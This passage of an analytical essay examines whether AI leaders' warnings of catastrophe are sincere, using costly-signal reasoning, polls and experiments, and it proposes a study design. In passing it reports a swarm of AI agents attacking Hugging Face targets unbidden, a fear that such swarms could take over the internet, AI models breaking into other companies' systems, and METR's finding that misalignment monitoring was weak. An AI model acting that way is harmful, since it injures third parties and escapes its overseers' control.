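On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to slow down together. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

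Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year because it had too much safety work to do. That may have been a real sacrifice, although companies also delay listings for ordinary financial reasons.

Supporting a joint slowdown requires little sacrifice, because nobody has to slow down until the others agree. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls, but Musk signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause. He founded his own AI company the same year.

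A joint slowdown could even be profitable. Companies that agree to train fewer models save money, and none of them loses customers to a faster rival. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as an argument for the plan, but it also explains why someone who doesn't believe the warnings might support it. Berkowitz adds that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

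Four subscribers to AI services made a similar argument in court, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They sued on 18 September, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required. They also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. These are allegations, and publicly agreeing with an essay does not obviously create a contract.

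The suit did burden the people who had called for a slowdown. Amodei had foreseen the legal risk, and his essay asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). But the legal risk does little to show whether executives believed their warnings, because those who wanted to weaken competition would also have had a reason to accept it.

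The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down by itself. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also point out that the laboratories could in theory slow down alone at any time. Doing so is much more convincing, because the company that slows down falls behind its rivals.

Amodei's essay contained one commitment of this kind. Anthropic would give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, and the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the company kept its promises. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with this access could expose a company that presents its models as stronger or less dangerous than they are.

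Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators had started work and that the company had put off training its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay would last at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from making models more capable to projects such as alignment.

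Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. He also said that no incident had prompted the delay. That makes it better evidence than OpenAI's pauses, since Anthropic did not have a leak to repair.

The delay could still have had other causes. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November, and looking careful was useful while Congress was considering new restrictions. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company had raised $81 billion in its listing on 19 November. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days later, too late to attract investors to the listing or frighten them away.

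The six-week delay is also short compared with what Amodei says is necessary. In September he wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, and six weeks is only 6% to 12% of that. He considers a full stop undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and someone who sincerely believes the warnings could also hold that view. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

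The table ranks these acts from the most to the least effective at separating people who believe their warnings from people who are merely promoting AI. The middle of the order is debatable.

| Act | Expected cost | Why a disbeliever might have done it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refuses to sign | About $1.7 million | Resentment of OpenAI |
| Coxon resigns before his shares vest | His job and some Anthropic shares | Fame |
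| Hinton warns about his own field | Some pride in his life's work | He was ready to retire and had little to lose |
| Anthropic delays training alone | At least six weeks of its lead | To look careful while Congress considers new laws, or because it was not ready |
| Hubinger and Marks agree with Coxon | Possible trouble at work | They could guess that their employer would tolerate it |
| OpenAI pauses training | Less than four weeks of some work | It had security failures to repair |
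| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Sales to most customers | Publicity, or too little computing power |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-2 | Criticism from researchers | Publicity, with no sales to lose |
| Executives endorse a joint slowdown | Little unless rivals agree, apart from legal risk | To save money and avoid stricter laws |

The individuals who left are more credible than the companies, partly because their motives are simpler. Kokotajlo decided what to do with his own money, while a company's decision is a compromise among executives, lawyers and investors, some of whom may support it for reasons unrelated to the warning.

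### Why a sincere warning can still be wrong

Some of the best evidence of sincerity comes from what people say inside the companies. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. An employee who argues for this at work wins no customers and may annoy colleagues and delay a product. If Axios's account is accurate, the fear isn't just made up for the public.

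But private belief bears on sincerity and not on accuracy. A costly act has the same limitation, and a calculation shows how severe it can be. Suppose that AI insiders are as easily alarmed as the retired hydrologist, and would come to fear a catastrophe with probability 0.90 if the danger were real and 0.70 if it were not. Suppose also that a frightened insider would resign and give up valuable shares with probability 0.10, and one who was not frightened with probability 0.001. All four numbers are invented. The chance of such a resignation if the danger is real is

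0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0901

and if it is not real, the chance is

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.0703

The likelihood ratio is about 1.28. The resignation is a hundred times more likely to come from a believer than from a disbeliever, yet it should raise a listener's estimate of the danger only from 20% to 24%. A bigger sacrifice would hardly help. Even if no disbeliever would ever resign, the ratio could not exceed the hydrologist's, about 1.29, because the resignation would then only make the listener certain that an insider is afraid.

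The result is very different if insiders are hard to frighten. If only 10% of them would be afraid when there was no danger, the same resignation would have a likelihood ratio of about 8.3 and raise the estimate to 67%. Once a listener accepts that Coxon and Kokotajlo mean what they say, more proof of their sincerity helps little. The listener needs to know how easily people in their position become frightened, or look at the evidence that frightened them.

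Outside reviewers can help with the second of these. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do that much harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

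A reader can use this review without deciding whether Anthropic's executives are honest. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An employee could not have given the public that information by making a sacrifice, however large.

METR has some knowledge bias too. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and people who evaluate dangerous AI for a living probably worried about it beforehand. Listeners might therefore have expected METR to find a high risk, so its agreement that the risk was low deserves some extra weight. But the review covered models that existed in July, so it cannot confirm or refute Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, which depends on models that nobody has built.

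Reviewers also depend on what a company's employees are free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

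Being dismissed is weaker evidence of belief than resigning, because the researchers may not have expected to lose their jobs. The dismissals matter more for their effect on other employees. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, a worried employee now risks more by speaking to an evaluator, and silence from OpenAI's staff is less reassuring than it used to be. But employees who handle information properly have nothing to fear if OpenAI's account is correct. The company could make that account more credible by letting an independent person compare the researchers' messages with the rules they allegedly broke.

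## How does the public read warnings from AI companies?

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half said that AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. The remaining quarter or so gave neither answer, presumably because many were unsure.

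When the same people rated the danger itself, 17% of the whole sample thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives the combined figure of 63%. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that only 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent.

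Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying", but people may agree with the leaders without having been persuaded by them. Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders sincere, at least one in eight must see the risk without considering the leaders sincere. Those people can hardly have become worried by taking the executives at their word.

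The question about marketing also covered only reporting bias. Both people who think Amodei is right and people who think he is honest but biased by too many years among people who fear AI would say that he genuinely believes his warnings. Richard Seymour, who accepts that Anthropic's frightened researchers are sincere but thinks they misunderstand their own models, would have had to give the same answer as Evan Hubinger. The half who chose "genuinely believe" therefore include an unknown number of people who suspect knowledge bias. The two answers are also compatible, since a company can believe a warning and enjoy the publicity.

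### Distrust of the people giving the warnings

Americans who take the danger of AI seriously mostly do not trust the people in charge of it. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* that 69% did not trust Sam Altman, 70% Elon Musk and 71% Mark Zuckerberg. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

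These results don't support the idea that warning about one's own product earns general trust. Altman and Musk have both called AI a threat to humanity's survival, while Zuckerberg called such fears hysterical, yet the three scored almost the same. Nadella had said he wasn't worried. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because young people have many other reasons for liking or disliking these men.

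Trust in companies is low as well. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 29, it fell from 30% to 20%. But "businesses" includes banks that use AI to screen loan applications, so this is only indirect evidence about trust in the few companies that build the most capable models.

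Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, in results published on 30 September, that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also reports that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. At least 47% of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) therefore share the executives' stated fear but have little or no trust in them.

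People can consistently distrust AI executives and still take their warnings seriously. CNBC's respondents were judging whether executives would act responsibly, not whether they tell the truth. Similarly, if a landlord known for neglecting repairs tells his tenants that the boiler might explode, they should listen even though they can't trust him to maintain it, especially since his neglect makes an explosion more likely.

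In March and April 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering questions aloud. It quoted Musk's statements that AI is an existential risk and much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage that risk. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that the warnings "landed with many respondents", but a majority did not trust him to manage the danger. Several people pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the thing he warned about. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better qualified than most.

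Everyone in that survey was told the warning came from Musk, so the results can't show whether people would have received it better from someone else. Musk is also an unusual speaker. When the researchers asked about his ownership of the chatbot Grok, people's answers depended mainly on what they already thought of him.

Slingshot Strategies found that one company, Anthropic, did earn credit. People in both parties praised its refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and some took the government's blacklisting of the company as proof that it was right. Anthropic had given up a large customer, so the praise is much as a theory of costly signals would predict. But people were judging the company's ethics, and someone can applaud the refusal without believing anything Anthropic says about extinction.

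Most respondents knew too little about AI companies to tell them apart. They may have had a vague idea of what technology companies say, but a particular company's warning could hardly surprise them.

### How worried people are

Pollsters have found that anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of Americans fear for humanity's future, depending on how the question is worded. At the low end, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters around the start of June and found that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Quinnipiac, by contrast, asked only whether respondents were "concerned", which is easier to agree with because people can be concerned about something they don't expect to happen.

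The fear also predates the alarm of September 2026. Fortune's *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat* (2023) describes a poll from May 2023, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes one from that July, and Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes one from 2025.

| When | Source | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Fortune | AI could threaten humanity | 61% |
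| July 2023 | Axios | AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence | About 75% |
| 2025 | Android Central | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| September 2026 | The Express Tribune | There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

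No two rows in the table have the same question, so the table can't be read as a trend. The drop from 53% to 27%, for example, may have more to do with the wording, or with interviewing only registered voters, than with a change in opinion.

However many voters really expected AI to cause human extinction, few made AI a political priority in June. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these two figures imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on what people wanted politicians to work on.

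Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, which is probably part of the explanation. People may also put prices or health care first because they think a government can do something about those. Or they may not quite mean what they tell pollsters. Saying that extinction is likely has no consequences for a respondent, so listeners should be as careful with that answer as with an executive's signature on a statement.

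Campaigners face the same problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different AI dangers on 1,063 people to see which would move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. People support restraint when a pollster offers it, but that is far from choosing a candidate because of it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of people polled by the Associated Press and NORC said AI was developing too fast.

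### Why people might believe someone they distrust

One explanation is augmentation, in which people take a company's warning about its own product as an admission against interest and believe it even if they dislike the company. People do seem to discount messages they expect. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that voters were suspicious of politicians and technology executives who promise that the whole country will share in the wealth from AI.

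If the executives' admissions were persuading people, concern should have risen after the warnings of September 2026. The evidence on this is mixed. A YouGov article, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), reported growing concern in a poll taken later that month. But in Quinnipiac University's poll, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March. That question was only about daily life, so the figure could have stayed the same while people became more afraid of a catastrophe such as extinction. Even a rise in September wouldn't show that the executives had persuaded anyone, because people were also reading that AI models had broken into other companies' systems and may have been reacting to that instead.

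Another explanation is that people were already afraid. If 61% thought in 2023 that AI could threaten humanity, most Americans already believed what AI leaders warned of in 2026. They could agree with Altman without trusting him. Agreement may even have made the leaders seem more sincere, because someone who is sure that AI is dangerous can easily believe that the people building it are frightened.

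But the public's fear in 2023 was not independent of what people at the companies had said. Musk had been warning the public for years. Fortune's article called the poll result unsurprising because there had been so many warnings, many from people building the systems. The apparent prior fear in 2026 may partly result from earlier admissions.

Prior fear also doesn't explain who is afraid. In the May 2023 poll, 70% of Trump voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. By September 2026 the gap had reversed, with 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk. The polls used different questions and grouped people by their votes in different elections, so some of this reversal may not be real. But Trump had been dismissing the danger by then, and some of his voters may have adopted his view, as the studies of partisan messengers would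 suggest.

People might also believe the warning because they have heard it from someone else. In autumn 2025 the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that university researchers were among the sources people trusted most for guidance on AI safety, and that one in five people trusted nobody. Someone who distrusts Altman could therefore accept the warning from Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio and give no weight to Altman's agreement.

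The review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* describes an earlier American survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which university researchers were also the most trusted group and Facebook the least trusted. But people can trust academics without knowing what they think about extinction, and none of these pollsters asked where people had heard the warning. In the Bryson Gillette survey, however, the 15% of adults who knew least about what AI can do trusted university researchers, non-profit researchers and AI company executives equally, so an academic's agreement may add little for them.

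Finally, distrust could itself be a reason for fear, as it was for the landlord's tenants. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. For anyone who counts AI executives among the people to fear, distrusting them and fearing AI are nearly the same attitude. Zhang and Dafoe's survey is some evidence against this. If distrust made people afraid of AI, it should also have made them less supportive of developing it, but people's trust in the organisations that develop AI did not predict their support. However, the survey was done around 2018, when few people had used a chatbot and the public's main worry about technology companies was privacy.

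Polls can't show which of these explanations is right, because each predicts respondents who both worry about AI and distrust its makers. Different explanations could also be true of different people. Finding out which matters most would require giving people the same warning from different speakers.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

Many researchers have shown that hearing a warning about AI can change people's minds. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, surveyed ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people, showing each group a different video or article. *Paper Summary*, a write-up of the results, reports that awareness of the danger increased in between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the item. The items included a video of Musk, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears and an article from Vox. Because they differed in arguments and length as well as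 speaker, the range of results can't show how much of the effect came from the speaker.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who came to hear Soares discuss his book at Harvard. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unrestrained AI development would cause extinction or something close to it was 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among those who called themselves experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study, and there was no other speaker to compare him with.

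A survey of 111 people trained in machine learning, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), came a little closer to answering this question. Participants read texts by different authors, including the academic computer scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. Comparing an academic with a former insider is useful here, but the two made different arguments, so a reader who preferred one text may have been responding to the reasoning rather than the person making it.

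The most suggestive result comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Groups of liberals and conservatives listened to scripts about AI and turned a dial to show their reactions. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the firm replaced the mention of the three executives with a description of the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of future catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

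If that is right, an admission against interest persuaded conservatives less than an event they could judge without trusting anybody's motives. But Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it made other changes between the rounds, such as adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. The firm was also looking for a story that would build support for regulation. The August script dropped the executives without adding another speaker, so the two rounds compare an appeal to authority with a piece of evidence. They do not show whether conservatives thought the executives were lying or mistaken.

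Fewer studies have randomly assigned the speaker, and those that did looked at other dangers. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, varied both the content and the source of messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups each read a claim that AI was either good or bad for the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, and the fifth read nothing.

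Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Those who had read nothing gave an average of 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved ratings from that average.

| Text | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The message made a large difference, but who delivered it made almost none. Brodeur and colleagues measured many other opinions, including support for regulation. They found a reliable difference between the speakers on only one, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI. With so many comparisons, chance could easily produce one such result.

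Speakers may still matter when the subject is AI. Neither a scientist nor a journalist has an obvious stake in how much electricity AI uses, and the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so readers had little reason to suspect either of them, and neither one's position was unexpected. The theory would predict a difference if the bad news had come from the head of a company that runs data centres.

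### An experiment that would separate the two suspicions

No experiment seems to have given people the same warning of an AI catastrophe from speakers with different interests, or established whether doubters suspect knowledge bias or reporting bias. Changing only the job title on a warning would not show which bias they suspect. Unlike an executive, an academic has no shares to sell but has also never seen an unreleased model, so if readers believed the academic more, either difference could be the reason. Similarly, a departing employee has given up a salary but may still share her old colleagues' assumptions, and an official may want more power to regulate.

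A better experiment would keep the speaker's job the same and vary her past and her audience separately, as Eagly, Wood and Chaiken did with their candidate for mayor. The speaker could be an invented researcher at an invented AI company, so that readers' opinions of Musk don't affect the results. Some readers would learn that she had feared AI since she was a student and had joined the company because of that fear. Others would learn that she used to write articles mocking such fears. She would speak either to donors deciding whether to fund more research on AI's dangers, who reward alarm, or to customers about to sign a large contract, who don't want to hear warnings.

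Half the readers would see her warn that the company could lose control of its next model, with catastrophic results. The other half would see her say that the company could not lose control of it. The 1978 experiment lacked this kind of opposite speech. The table shows which suspicion a reader could have in each version.

| Her past and her audience | Could explain a warning | Could explain reassurance |
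|---|---|---|
| Always worried, speaks to donors | Both biases | Neither |
| Always worried, speaks to customers | Knowledge bias | Reporting bias |
| Former sceptic, speaks to donors | Reporting bias | Knowledge bias |
| Former sceptic, speaks to customers | Neither | Both biases |

Two more groups would each read one of the speeches and be told only that a researcher at an AI company gave it, which would separate augmentation from discounting. A separate sample would read about the researcher without seeing the speech and predict what she would say, because the design fails if readers don't expect someone described as a worrier to express worry.

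Participants would estimate the chance of a catastrophe before and after reading. They would also be asked whether the speaker believes what she said and, separately, whether her view of the evidence is distorted, two questions that Politico's pollsters combined into one. Half would rate the speaker before giving their new estimate and half would rate her afterwards, to check whether judging her changes the estimate.

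Suppose the warning raised estimates by eight points when it came from the former sceptic and by two when it came from the lifelong worrier, regardless of the audience. Knowledge bias would then be the main obstacle, and AI researchers could not overcome it by resigning or publishing their private emails. If the audience made the difference instead, such proof of sincerity would help a good deal. If neither the speaker's past views nor the audience mattered, as with the scientist and the journalist, people would be judging the arguments, or not paying enough attention to notice who was speaking.

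The experiment would have to be large. In Wood's study, expectancy accounted for a little under 2% of the variation in opinion change, equivalent to a difference of slightly under 0.3 standard deviations between two equal groups. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that size requires about 200 people on each side of a comparison, and an effect half as big requires about 800. With 400 people in each of the ten groups, 4,000 in all, the researchers could compare 800 readers of the worrier's warning with 800 readers of the sceptic's. They should also question everyone again a week later, because the differences between Berinsky's corrections had largely disappeared by then.
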